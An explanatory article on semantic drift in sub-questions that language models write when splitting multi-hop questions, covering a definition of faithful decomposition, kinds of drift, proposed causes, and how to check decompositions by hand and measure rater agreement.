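# Semantic drift in sub-questions written by language models

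## How a model splits a question, and when the split keeps its meaning

A language model often answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, answering each, and combining the results. Sometimes the easier questions, taken together, no longer mean the same thing as the original. This change of meaning is called semantic drift, and it can make the final answer wrong even when the model answers every easier question correctly. The error is easy to miss because each step looks fine by itself.

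Splitting matters most for multi-hop questions, which require joining two or more facts in sequence or comparing them. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI search agents, gives the example "What is the population of the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's architect?" Three sub-questions lead to the answer.

1. Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa? (Adrian Smith)
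2. Where was Adrian Smith born? (Chicago)
3. What is the population of Chicago? (about 2.7 million)

A list like this, together with the order of its items and the links between them, is a decomposition. The model or program step that writes the sub-questions is the decomposer, and the one that answers them is the solver. A single model often does both jobs. Adrian Smith and Chicago are bridge entities, which are found in one step and used in the next. The word "architect" is a constraint, a condition in the original question that the answer has to meet. If the decomposer asked for the structural engineer instead, the solver would arrive at a different town even if it answered every sub-question correctly.

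Human annotators did the splitting first. For *Break It Down*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) paid crowd workers to rewrite questions from ten existing datasets as ordered lists of simple steps, producing a collection of 83,978 examples called BREAK. Experts checked a random 500 and judged 97.4% correct, whereas a neural network the team trained for the same task managed 54%. From 2022, researchers could put a few worked examples in a large language model's prompt instead of training a network. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a GPT-3 model list the subproblems and then solve them in order. The model scored 99.7% on a hard test of translating commands into long sequences of actions, against 16.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. In self-ask, a method by Press and colleagues, the model writes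 and answers its own sub-questions, and *IterCOMP* (2026) credits the method with substantial gains. In *Decomposed Prompting*, by Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), the decomposer passes each sub-task to a separate prompt, model or ordinary program. Newer models need less of this help. When Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models correct decompositions in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, accuracy rose by as much as 29 percentage points among the open models. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose by 5 points at most and more often fell. Search agents still split questions because they have to write search queries.

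### Links, placeholders and recombination

The Burj Khalifa decomposition is a straight chain, but many are not. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a set of about 25,000 multi-hop questions, represents each question as a graph with one node per step and an arrow wherever a step relies on an earlier answer. One of the questions is about the number of Germans in a former colony, identified only by its continent (the one Aruba belongs to) and its colonial ruler (the country of a place called Prazeres). The solver can look up South America and Portugal in either order, but it needs both to identify Brazil, and it must identify Brazil before it can look for the number of Germans.

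Comparison questions are different because their lookups don't depend on each other. To find out which of two films came out first, a model looks up both release dates and compares them. Some questions also leave a step unstated. *ConRAG* (2026) describes a type in which a single relation, such as "paternal grandfather", stands for two (the father of the father), so the wording doesn't mention the bridge entity and the decomposer has to supply it.

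A decomposer that writes all its sub-questions in advance doesn't yet have the answer "Adrian Smith" to put into the second one, so it writes a placeholder. In BREAK's notation, the second step would read "the birthplace of #1", where #1 stands for whatever the first step returns. Madhwal and colleagues write {answer_1} instead. A program fills in the answer when it arrives. A placeholder can also hold a list. For the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, Madhwal and colleagues' first step returns all the founding members, the next finds the capital of each, and the last picks the northernmost. If the solver returned only one country in the first step, the remaining steps would still run without an error, but the last would have only one capital to choose from.

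Recombination then turns the sub-answers into a final answer. In a chain, the last sub-answer is already the final answer. A comparison needs a further operation, which either a fixed rule or a model can carry out. Zhou and colleagues append the original question to the end of the list, so the model answers it with the earlier answers in view. In one of their set-ups, Madhwal and colleagues give a model the chain of sub-questions and answers and instruct it to use nothing else. Repeating the original wording at the end gives the model a chance to detect drift in the steps, but an instruction to rely on the chain alone leaves it little room to correct that drift.

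### Planning ahead or one step at a time

Least-to-most prompting produces the full list of subproblems before solving any of them. In Khot and colleagues' method, the decomposer writes one sub-question, receives the answer, and then writes the next using the full history of questions and answers. It stops when it produces a marker indicating that no sub-questions remain.

A person or a program can inspect a complete plan before the solver starts. But the decomposer has to write every sub-question in that plan before seeing any answers. Suppose the architect of the tower turned out to be a firm. "Where was #1 born?" would then make no sense, and a fixed plan could not replace it. A stepwise decomposer could ask instead who led the design, which may or may not be what the user meant. However, each new sub-question is another chance to drift from the original question, and there is no written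 plan to check it against.

A model can answer sub-questions one at a time without writing them one at a time. The set-up that Madhwal and colleagues call Incremental sends each sub-question to the model in its own call, without the original question or the other steps, but the plan stays the same except for its placeholders, which are filled in along the way.

### What a faithful decomposition is

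Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, a study of models that train on answers they have assembled from smaller ones, give a compact test. A composition is valid if correct answers at every step produce the correct answer to the whole problem. Write T(x) for the true answer to a question x, x₁ to xₘ for its sub-questions, and A for the rule that combines the sub-answers. Slightly simplified, their condition is:

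A(T(x₁), …, T(xₘ)) = T(x)

This definition is nearly right, but it considers only the actual facts. A decomposer might turn "What is the capital of the country where Everest is?" into "What is the capital of Nepal?" The answer to both is Kathmandu (setting aside that the border with China runs over the summit), so the equation holds. But the two questions do not mean the same thing. If the border ran a little further south, putting Everest wholly in China, the answer to the original would be Beijing, while the answer to the replacement would still be Kathmandu.

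In a standard account from philosophy of language, which Groenendijk and Stokhof proposed in 1984, the meaning of a question is a function from possible worlds to answers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Questions*). A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the function gives the question's true and exhaustive answer in each one. Two questions that have the same answer in our world but different answers in another possible world therefore have different meanings.

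Put together, the two ideas give a definition. Let Q(w) be the true, complete answer to the original question in world w. Let a₁ be the correct answer in w to the first sub-question, a₂ the correct answer in w to the next one once a₁ has filled its placeholder, and so on up to aₘ. The decomposition is faithful if

A(a₁, …, aₘ) = Q(w), for every world w in which the original question has an answer.

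The restriction at the end is needed because questions carry presuppositions. A question about the birthplace of the tower's architect presupposes that the tower had an architect, and in a world where it had none, the question has no answer for the sub-questions to match. The sub-questions have drifted if they break the equality in some world, even if it holds in ours.

The Burj Khalifa decomposition passes. If an architect born in Lisbon had designed the tower, the steps would return that architect, then Lisbon, then the population of Lisbon, which would be the correct answer to the original question. A model that already has Adrian Smith's hometown in memory might instead write a single sub-question, "What is the population of Chicago?" This returns the right answer, 2.7 million, in one step, but it would still return Chicago's population if the architect had come from Lisbon.

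Imaginary worlds matter for real systems mainly because the decomposer can mistake one for the real world. If it had misremembered the birthplace, no later step would have caught the mistake, because none of them looks the birthplace up. Plans that a system stores and reuses have a similar problem when the facts change.

"Where was Adrian Smith born?" is acceptable and "the capital of Nepal" is not, even though each puts a name where the user had a description. The solver supplied "Adrian Smith" in answer to the previous sub-question, and would have supplied another name had the facts been different. The decomposer wrote "Nepal" without using a sub-question to find the name. Faithfulness therefore depends on the whole procedure and cannot be judged from one finished sub-question alone.

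Trivedi and colleagues found a related problem in datasets, where a system can sometimes answer a multi-step question without following every step. To answer one existing question, a system must name the satirical novel that made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The accompanying passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so the system can answer correctly without identifying the writer. Their analysis shows why such a shortcut can succeed more often than working through every step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, it completes a chain of k steps with probability at most pᵏ, which is about 73% for p = 0.9 and three steps. A model that skips to the last step succeeds with some probability r that does not shrink as the chain grows. To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues deleted the earlier answer from each dependent sub-question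 and kept only pairs that a strong model then failed to answer. On questions without such a filter, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the system followed the steps in the question.

The definition is too loose for questions whose answers could not have been different. The smallest prime above 12 is 13 in every possible world, and so is half of 26. A decomposer could swap one question for the other and still count as faithful, even though the two questions differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) covers the general problem of contents that differ despite being true in exactly the same worlds. For arithmetic and logic, then, a checker has to look at the steps as well as the answers they would return.

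The definition rightly allows a decomposition to differ a good deal from the reference decomposition, the version people have checked and use as the standard, without counting as drift. Wolfson and colleagues show two decompositions of a request for Thursday flights from Atlanta to Baltimore. One has five steps and the other three, in a different order and with different wording, but both keep the meaning.

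"Semantic drift" can also mean the slide from correct facts into error in a long generated text, which *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) measured in model-written biographies. "Faithful" can also describe reasoning that reflects how a model reached its answer, and *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses the word in a sense close to this.

### Three errors that are not drift

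A system can decompose a question faithfully and still fail, most simply by answering a sub-question wrongly. Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, using a decomposition they had verified by hand: find the artist, then find the artist's date of birth. The model named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, so everything after that was about the wrong man. This resembles drift because the later step is about someone the user never asked about, but the sub-questions were sound. Rewriting them would not have helped, because the model failed for lack of a fact.

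Retrieval can also fail in systems that look things up. Wolfson and colleagues ran a search for each step of their human-written decompositions, on questions that each needed two particular Wikipedia paragraphs. The search found both paragraphs for 59.2% of the questions, compared with 46.3% when they searched with the undivided question. About four in ten questions therefore lacked the full evidence, even though almost all the decompositions were correct. The search engine dated from 2020 and matched words, so a current one should do better. A missing paragraph usually leads to a wrong sub-answer, but the remedy is better search, and the solver may not need better knowledge.

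In the remaining case, bad recombination, the sub-answers are right but the system combines them wrongly. Zhou and colleagues had a model join the last letters of the words in a list, adding one letter at a time. Most of its mistakes came from the joining. For instance, it correctly reached "dte" and "w" but then returned "dte". The same weakness appears without a written plan. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* reports that models that could answer both halves of a two-step question still failed the whole question up to 18% of the time.

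Sometimes the error is in the rule for combining sub-answers. Shin and colleagues built long sums out of short ones by adding blocks of digits separately and writing the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both are correct, but the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405. Strictly, this decomposition is unfaithful, because correct sub-answers combined as planned give a false result. But the sub-questions have not drifted, because their answers contain everything needed to find the sum, and a rule that carried the 1 would give the correct total.

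## The kinds of drift and how to spot each

A reader can spot drift by comparing the sub-questions with the original question. *THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026), which describes a system that checks and repairs its own plan as it goes, divides drift into two broad types. In a frame shift, a sub-question departs from the intended plan of steps. In an anchor shift, the plan still looks right, but a step has lost the entity it should be about. Someone judging a decomposition needs finer distinctions, because different kinds of drift appear in different words. A sub-question can also drift in two ways at once.

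### Dropped constraint

In *Text Modular Networks*, Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) built a decomposer that writes sub-questions for two existing solvers, a reading-comprehension model and a small calculator program. They examined 30 questions the system got wrong and found that three of the decompositions had lost a key part of the original question. One sub-question was "When did Killgrew marry?" when it should have been "When did Killgrew marry Catherine?" If Killgrew married twice, the solver could answer the sub-question correctly with the date of the other wedding.

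To catch an omission, a reader can mark each condition in the original question (dates, places, roles, names, units) and look for it in the sub-questions. A condition need not appear in every step. "Architect" belongs only in the first step of the Burj Khalifa chain, because later steps can use the name Adrian Smith instead. "Catherine" is an omission because it appears in none of the sub-questions.

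A sub-question can easily lose the unit that the original question asked for. *StressEval* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for turning a model's failures into new test questions, describes a model that had to say which plan was cheaper per month. The table listed some prices by the month and others by the year, and the model compared them without converting. A decomposer would invite the same mistake by asking only "What does plan A cost?" and "What does plan B cost?" If A costs $15 a month and B costs $120 a year, the solver can report both prices correctly and the system may still pick A, even though B costs $10 a month.

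### Changed relation

An and colleagues show a drifted version of the Burj Khalifa chain next to the faithful one. In the drifted version, the decomposer has replaced "architect" with "chief structural engineer".

1. Who was the chief structural engineer of the Burj Khalifa? (William F. Baker)
2. Where was William F. Baker born? (Fulton, Missouri)
3. What is the population of Fulton? (about 12,000)

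Every answer is correct, but the answer to the original question is Chicago's 2.7 million, so the result is too small by a factor of more than 200. The second and third steps differ from the faithful chain only in the names, so a reader who starts from the end will find nothing wrong with them. The error is in the first line, where the sub-question has a different role from the original question. It is also visible in the agent's closing answer, which describes Baker as the chief structural engineer when the user asked about an architect.

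A decomposer can also reverse a relation. To find the birthplace of Plato's teacher, it should ask who taught Plato, which leads to Socrates and Athens. If it asks whom Plato taught, it gets Aristotle and the wrong birthplace, Stagira. The two sub-questions share nearly all their words, so the reader can't spot the error by looking for missing words and has to check who does what to whom.

### Swapped entity

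Ling and colleagues give the example of a system asked which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The first sub-question, "Who is the author of The Hobbit?", is faithful. But the search returns a page about the film director Peter Jackson, which mentions *The Hobbit* as a film, and the system accepts him as the author. It then asks "Which university did Peter Jackson attend?" and searches his biographies for the answer. A checker that only compares each answer with the retrieved text may approve this second step, because the text is about Jackson's education. No later step will return to the actual author, J. R. R. Tolkien.

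The plan is sound, but the solver supplied the wrong name, as with the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*. The finished sub-question looks just like one from a decomposer that had confused the two men. In either case, it helps to go back a step and compare the name with the description it should fit. Jackson made films, and the question was about the author of a book.

The decomposer makes the swap when it misreads a name in the original question. Another of Ling and colleagues' questions asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". "Apple" here is an album, the member is Andrew Wood, and the answer is Malfunkshun. A system that takes Apple to be the company will look for a product launch, and its later steps can be consistent with one another and still be about the wrong thing. A reader can spot the error from the mismatch in type,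 because the sub-question refers to a company where the original question needs an album.

### Added assumption

Khot and colleagues trained their 2020 decomposer on sub-questions generated by another model that had been given a passage of text, and the sub-questions sometimes included details from the passage. For "When was the 44th US President born?" they give the sub-question "Who was the 44th President from Hawaii?" The added detail is harmless here because the answer is still Barack Obama. But the original question does not mention Hawaii, and if the 44th president had come from Ohio, the sub-question would have had no answer. In an extreme case, the decomposer includes the answer itself in the sub-question.

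A false assumption in a sub-question does more damage. Suppose a user asks where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The architect was Jørn Utzon, who was born in Copenhagen, but the decomposer assumes he was Australian and writes the sub-question "Which Australian architect worked on the Sydney Opera House?" The solver can correctly name Peter Hall, who took over after Utzon resigned, and the system will then report Hall's birthplace.

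Added assumptions usually introduce new words, so Khot and colleagues used a program to count them. Ignoring function words such as "the", the program measured how many words the sub-questions added and how many they left out, each as a share of the words in the original question. It kept a decomposition only if each share was below 30% and their sum was below 40%.

Their own example shows how rough this filter is. Suppose the second step is "When was Barack Obama born?" The original question has four content words: 44th, US, President and born. The decomposition adds "Hawaii" and drops "US", which is 25% each and 50% together, so the filter rejects it. If the sub-question had kept "US", the decomposition would have passed even with "Hawaii" added. But the filter would reject the faithful Burj Khalifa chain, because it has "born" where the original has "birthplace". One word in five is new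 and one in five is missing, which adds up to exactly 40%.

Sometimes a decomposer needs new words. One of Khot and colleagues' questions was how many years the services sector took to rebound. To answer it, the decomposer also had to ask when the sector started "to take a dip", which the question doesn't mention. A new word is a reason to check whether it narrows the question.

### Lost order or dependency

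Two decompositions with the same conditions can give different answers if they apply those conditions in a different order. Take the question "Who was the last British prime minister before Thatcher to win a general election?" The system should first find the prime ministers before Thatcher who won one, and then take the last of them, Harold Wilson. A decomposer might instead start with "Who was the last prime minister before Thatcher?" That was James Callaghan, who never won a general election, so the system either names him or reports that there is no answer. Questions with words such as "last", "first" and "largest" are at risk of this drift. These words pick one item out of a group, so the decomposer must finish defining the group before it picks.

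Splitting a question can also help a model get the order of events right. *RTQA* (2025), which describes a system for answering questions about dated facts, gives an example containing "before" and "last" that the model got wrong when it reasoned directly and right when it worked through three sub-questions. The paper still lists decomposition as a source of error, because some sub-questions were illogical and the system could not execute others.

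A lost dependency is easier to see. A step that should build on an earlier answer contains neither the answer nor a placeholder for it. If the second Burj Khalifa step were "Where was the architect born?", a solver that sees only that line would have to guess which architect.

If a model gets the dates right but puts them in the wrong order, the sub-questions are probably not the cause. *Composition Collapse* (2026) examined models that could answer simple factual questions but failed to combine the answers. In 88 of the 181 failures it classed as structural, the model knew the individual dates but put them in the wrong order or misjudged where an interval began or ended. The error in these cases was in combining the dates, and better sub-questions would only supply dates the model already knew.

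### Changed answer type

The last step may return the wrong kind of answer. If a user asks which of two films came out first and the final sub-question is "In what year did the earlier film come out?", the system answers with a year instead of a title. Most readers would notice that, but the error is harder to spot when both answers are numbers. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a study of reasoning errors, gives the example of a model that computes an area when it has to find a perimeter. For a room of 3 by 5 metres, the perimeter is 16 metres and the area is 15 square metres, so only the unit shows the error.

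In the notation of Madhwal and colleagues, every step declares the type of its answer, such as a list of names or a single name. A program can then reject a single country where the plan needs a list. It would still accept an area in place of a perimeter unless the declared type included the unit.

### Irrelevant or repeated sub-questions

*Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that split questions about pictures into sub-questions. In one example, the question was why some men's vests were orange, and all the sub-questions covered the orange vests again. In another, the question was what relationship two people at a table had, and the sub-questions were about the colours of their clothes and the shape of the table. A solver that knew only that their shirts matched might wrongly conclude that a married couple were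 teammates.

Often, though, drift doesn't lead to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues show models answering the original question correctly after useless sub-questions, presumably because they could have answered it without any. A decomposition with a superfluous step can also still meet the definition of faithfulness, as long as the system ignores that step's answer when it combines the results. A superfluous step does harm when it distracts the solver or replaces a step that the question needed.

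Repetition is visible in the list of sub-questions. Checking how the system uses each answer helps reveal irrelevance. Khot and colleagues' filter discarded any decomposition with an answer that wasn't used in a later sub-question or the final answer. That rule needs care with comparisons, where the answers to two independent lookups are used together in a calculation.

Stronger models seem to have got rid of repetition before other kinds of drift. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V scored 97 for avoiding repetition but 75 for relevance, while three of the four open models scored below 50 on both. GPT-4V was also the judge, so its own scores may be unreliable, and all of these models are now old.

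### Splitting too finely

Drift can occur when a decomposer separates conditions that must apply to the same thing. Consider the question "Which actors won the Best Actor Oscar for a film they had directed themselves?" Laurence Olivier did, for *Hamlet*. A decomposer might split this into "Who has won the Best Actor Oscar?" and "Which of them have directed a film?" The answer then includes Denzel Washington, who has won the award and directed films, but won for a film that someone else directed. Both sub-answers are correct and no important word is missing, but the split removed the requirement that it be the same film. When an answer contains more names than expected, it's worth checking whether two steps should have been about the same thing.

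More often, splitting too finely only adds unnecessary sub-questions. Linders and Tomczak (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, tested a system that looks up facts about films in a database. The decomposer wrote extra sub-questions in about 16% of cases that needed only one lookup. They link these extra sub-questions to ambiguous questions, such as requests for a description of a film, and report that the answers were longer and sometimes overcomplicated. Their decomposer was a 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card, so the 16% is a poor guide to what larger models do.

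The same system sometimes split too little, leaving two lookups inside one sub-question. This can make the search fail, as in an example from Ling and colleagues. The user asks when the people who captured Malakoff (the French) came to the region where Philipsburg is. The intended Philipsburg is the capital on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin, and the answer is 1625. When the system used the single step "Where is Philipsburg located?", the search returned Philipsburg, Pennsylvania, and a second attempt also failed to find the right town. The system recovered by splitting that step in two. It first asked what Philipsburg is the capital of, which made clear which Philipsburg was meant, and then asked where that place is.

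### Why sub-questions drift

Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly after reading failed examples. Few have changed a suspected cause and measured whether the drift changed with it.

Ling and colleagues argue that a model's focus on the original question weakens as the chain grows, which they call attention decay. On their account, newly retrieved text crowds out the earlier conditions, and the model writes a sub-question it can answer confidently even if the answer does not help. The share of off-plan steps did rise with the length of the chain in their tests, but they did not measure the model's attention, so attention decay remains a hypothesis. Other explanations fit the same figures. Longer questions are harder to parse, and one early mistake can put every later step off the plan. Anchor shift also fits the account less well, because in two of the three rival methods they tested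 it was less common in three-step chains than in two-step ones. THOR, which keeps the question's entities and conditions in a structured memory, drifted less than those methods, as the account would predict, but it also checks and repairs its steps, which may explain the difference.

A second proposed cause is that a sub-question loses conditions when separated from its context. "Where was William Baker born?" is clear beside a question about the Burj Khalifa but ambiguous on its own, because many people have that name. A similar problem occurs in fact-checking, where systems split a long answer into separate claims. *VetScore* (2026), which does this for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 passages. Five had claims whose meaning had shifted slightly, and two had claims with an unresolved reference, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

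Madhwal and colleagues' results come closer to a test. Since their decompositions were correct, any loss came from how the model worked through them. On MuSiQue's questions, GPT-5.1 scored 7.8 percentage points lower when it saw each sub-question in isolation than when it answered the original question directly, and 0.4 points higher when it saw the whole plan. On all six datasets, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with isolated steps than with the whole plan, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did better with isolated steps.

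So missing context may hurt strong models, which can make use of it, while a weak model may gain more from having less to read. The whole-plan prompt also included a few worked examples, though, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison shows that isolation can spoil the answers to good sub-questions, but not whether isolation makes a decomposer write bad sub-questions.

The best-supported cause of drift is a wrong early answer that changes the next question, as in the *Hobbit* chain. This hardly needs an experiment to confirm, because the system builds each new sub-question from the previous answer, so a wrong name has to carry over. How often this happens still needs to be measured, since the *Hobbit* chain is only an illustration. In a related experiment, Ling and colleagues planted misleading documents among the ones a system could read. In the three systems they compared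 with their own, accuracy fell by 13% to 20% on two-step questions and by 19% to 30% on three-step questions. These drops would be expected if early mistakes spread, but the experiment measured final answers and did not track how the sub-questions changed.

Finally, the original question may have been ambiguous, as with Linders and Tomczak's film descriptions and the two meanings of "Apple". *Panini* (2026) describes a system that stores what it reads as linked questions and answers. Its error analysis found faulty decompositions particularly among long or ambiguous questions, where the sub-questions did not fit the available evidence and led the search down the wrong chain. Three groups noticed this problem independently, which is some support, but they all described examples, and none compared ambiguous questions with clear versions of the same questions. A simple test would be to add "the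 album" before "Apple" and count the drifted sub-questions again.

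## Checking a decomposition by hand

To count drifted sub-questions, someone has to decide which ones have drifted. They can do this by hand, using a fixed list of checks.

1. Read the original question on its own. Mark every constraint, and write down what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a person, a year or a country.
2. Next to each constraint, write the number of the sub-question that covers it. Then look in the sub-questions for conditions that the original does not contain.
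3. Check the order and the links. Each placeholder should point to the right earlier step, and a word such as "last" should apply only once the group is complete.
4. Compare the kind of answer the plan returns with the kind written down at the start.
5. Answer the sub-questions correctly, combine the answers as planned, and see whether the result answers the original question.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for search agents, uses a similar checklist. An AI auditor divides each question into spans, including descriptions, dates, comparisons, exclusions and the attribute requested, and links each span to the one or more steps that cover it. A step can cover several spans. A human reviewer then marks "agree" or "disagree" beside each span. The auditor takes the constraints from the wording of the question and treats the proposed steps as provisional.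 A person should do the same, because a constraint is easy to overlook after reading a plan that leaves it out.

A constraint can also be only partly covered. One of their questions describes a magazine article about the great-aunt of "the editor". The steps led to Hannah Breece, the great-aunt of Jane Jacobs, who had prepared Breece's memoir for publication. The auditor marked the constraint as partly covered because nothing showed that Jacobs had edited a magazine with an article about Breece. A reviewer looking only for a great-aunt and an editor would have marked it as fully covered.

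Answering the steps with real facts will not reveal the problem with a sub-question such as "What is the capital of Nepal?", which gives the right answer only if Everest is in Nepal. The rater should therefore also imagine a different fact, such as Everest being in Peru, and check whether the plan would return the answer that would then be right.

### A slip in a checked reference

Madhwal and colleagues verified all their reference decompositions by hand. The one they print as an illustration, for the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, still has a slip. Its last sub-question is "Which is the northernmost city in capital among {answer_2}?" The checklist gives this result:

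| Part of the original question | Covered by |
|---|---|
| Founding members of the European Union | Step 1 |
| Capital city of each | Step 2 |
| Northernmost | Step 3 |
| Which member (the answer requested) | No step |

If the founding members are the six countries that started the European Economic Community, answering the sub-questions correctly leads to Berlin, but the answer to the original question is Germany. The answer type has changed from a country to a city. Adding a sub-question that asks which member has that city as its capital would fix this.

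The phrase "founding member" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the twelve countries that signed the treaty creating the European Union under that name, in which case the northernmost capital is Copenhagen. Two raters could therefore disagree about the answer to the first step. This ambiguity is not drift, because the sub-question repeats the original phrase and so allows the same two readings.

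One printed example can't show how often the references contain errors, and the version in the dataset may differ from it. When the team checked its material, it removed 55 of 1,488 questions (3.7%), some because they were ambiguous or depended on the current date, others because the decomposition was malformed or did not lead to the answer. In HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, it removed 26 of 300. Anyone who plans to score a decomposition against references should first check a sample of the references for the same problems, since a wrong reference will count against correct decompositions.

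### Checking the parts and the whole

Work on database queries suggests that people find more errors when they check one part at a time. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, studied queries that a language model had written in SQL, the standard database language. Their system splits a query into blocks and gives each block its own sub-question. Twenty students who knew SQL each judged one query as a whole and another in blocks. They caught 36% of the faulty queries when judging them whole and 91% when judging them in blocks. With blocks, they rejected no correct queries and located the error in nine of their ten rejections. The percentages come from only about 11 faulty queries in each condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

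The comparison with sub-questions is imperfect because only the blocks are guaranteed to add up to the original. A rater who finds every sub-question sensible still has to check whether together they mean the same as the original question.

Even with SQL, checking the parts was not enough. In a further test, a language model caught 97 of 243 faulty queries when it checked them block by block and 61 when it checked them whole. But the block check had missed 13 of those 61, and some of the missed errors were in how the steps fitted together. In one query, a step that joined two tables and a later step that grouped the results each looked correct, but together they produced extra rows. The split question about actors who won an Oscar for a film they had directed has the same weakness. Rejecting any query that failed either check raised the number caught to 110, with only one or two more false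 rejections.

More checks also mean more chances to reject something sound. When the team moved from whole queries to very small blocks, the share of errors that three language models caught rose by 27 to 35 percentage points, but the share of correct queries they accepted fell by 29 to 35 points. For example, if a rater wrongly fails a sound item 3% of the time, and a form has ten independent items, the rater will fail 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of sound decompositions on at least one item. A failed item should therefore get a second look before anyone rejects the decomposition.

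### How well people recognise and split questions

Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested some of the skills needed to check a decomposition by hand. They recruited 40 crowd workers and excluded one whose answers did not make sense. The participants split multi-hop questions correctly 78.2% of the time. When they were given the sub-questions with their answers and only had to combine them, they were right 97.3% of the time. They did worst at judging whether a question needed one fact or several, a two-way choice they got right 67.9% of the time. Although this task came last, after they had seen many examples of both kinds, they mistook about a third of the multi-hop questions for simple ones.

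These figures suggest that untrained raters may overlook a sub-question that still contains two steps, though they are not error rates for raters, because the participants wrote decompositions and did not judge other people's. When participants answered questions from a set of passages, one of their most common mistakes was to answer a different question, such as by naming a person when the question was about a date. This is a good reason to write down the answer type before reading the sub-questions.

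The participants' most common mistake when splitting questions was to leave out the final step that combines the answers, especially when it was obvious. For example, the instructions included the question of whether *The Goonies* or *Pretty in Pink* came out first. The example answer has two steps for the release dates, a third for the earlier year and a fourth for the film released in that year. By this standard, a participant who wrote only the first two steps would have made an error. But if a program compares the dates and returns the title, those two steps are a faithful decomposition. The 78.2% may therefore be too low an estimate of how well people split questions for a system that combines the answers itself. A rater can't judge the decomposition of a comparison question without knowing how the system combines the answers.

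Participants took an average of 20 seconds to split a question and 139 seconds to answer a single-fact question from 10 to 20 paragraphs of text. In an audit, answering the steps is likely to take up most of a rater's time, so looking up the correct sub-answers once and giving them to every rater saves work.

### What raters should see and judge

Raters should see the original question first, without the sub-questions, so they can list its constraints. They then need the full decomposition with its placeholders unfilled, the links between steps, and the rule for combining the answers. If a name is ambiguous, as "Apple" was in the question about Mother Love Bone, they also need to know what it refers to. Verified sub-answers can come last, when the raters work through the decomposition.

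It is better to hide the system's final answer from raters, since a correct answer can make a poor decomposition look better. The model's name could also sway them, which is why *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a study of splitting long answers into separate claims, hid from its annotators which method had produced each split. Raters can consult the reference decomposition after recording their own verdict, because seeing it earlier may lead them to reject a faithful plan that takes a different route.

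The criteria should address meaning as directly as possible, because criteria with other purposes can miss drift. In a 2024 study of questions about pictures, Zhang and colleagues scored sub-questions for groundedness, relevance and lack of repetition. A sub-question is grounded if the picture or common knowledge can answer it. For example, if the original question is whether it is safe to cross the road, a sub-question about the seconds left on the traffic light is ungrounded when the light has no countdown. All three criteria apply to single sub-questions, and none covers whether the set is complete, so a set could score full marks on each and still omit a constraint from the original question.

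Ko, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, checked decompositions for completeness. They built their dataset, DepthQA, by having GPT-4 Turbo split difficult science questions into simpler ones and then split those again. Their criterion of comprehensiveness required the simpler questions to cover the concepts needed for the harder one. Human annotators judged 22 of 25 first-level splits (88%) and 79 of 100 second-level splits fully comprehensive, and most of the rest partly so.

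Their other criteria were that a sub-question should not give away the answer to the harder question and should not be a yes/no question. The rule against giving away answers helps catch decomposers that put the answer into a sub-question. The rule against yes/no questions is meant to test models more thoroughly and has nothing to do with faithfulness, so a question like "Was the bridge open by 1900?" can still be a good step.

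For drift, a short form with yes/no items is probably enough:

- Do the sub-questions cover every constraint?
- Do they avoid adding conditions?
- Are the order and links right?
- Does the plan return the right kind of answer?
- Would correct sub-answers always give the correct final answer?

The last item determines the verdict, and the others help locate the problem. Raters also need a space to name the faulty step, because the system's builder can't tell what to fix from a verdict of "invalid" alone.

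### Measuring agreement

At least two people should rate each decomposition independently. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading text, had six annotators check 150 items, with two annotators per item. Every pair of annotators shared exactly 10 items, so each person rated 50. This arrangement helps show whether disagreements come from one annotator or from particular items. The annotators did not discuss the items and took the source facts as correct. Taking the facts as correct also suits a check for drift, because whether they are true is a separate question.

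The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same verdict. It can be high just because nearly all the decompositions are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement between two raters and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more raters.

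Suppose two raters each judge 100 decompositions and each reject three, with no overlap. They agree on the other 94, so pₒ is 0.94. The agreement expected by chance is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942, so kappa is about −0.03. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports a similar result. Two groups of people gave identical scores on 97.05% of items for one criterion, but kappa was −0.01. Almost every item had received the top score, so a few differences were enough to bring kappa down.

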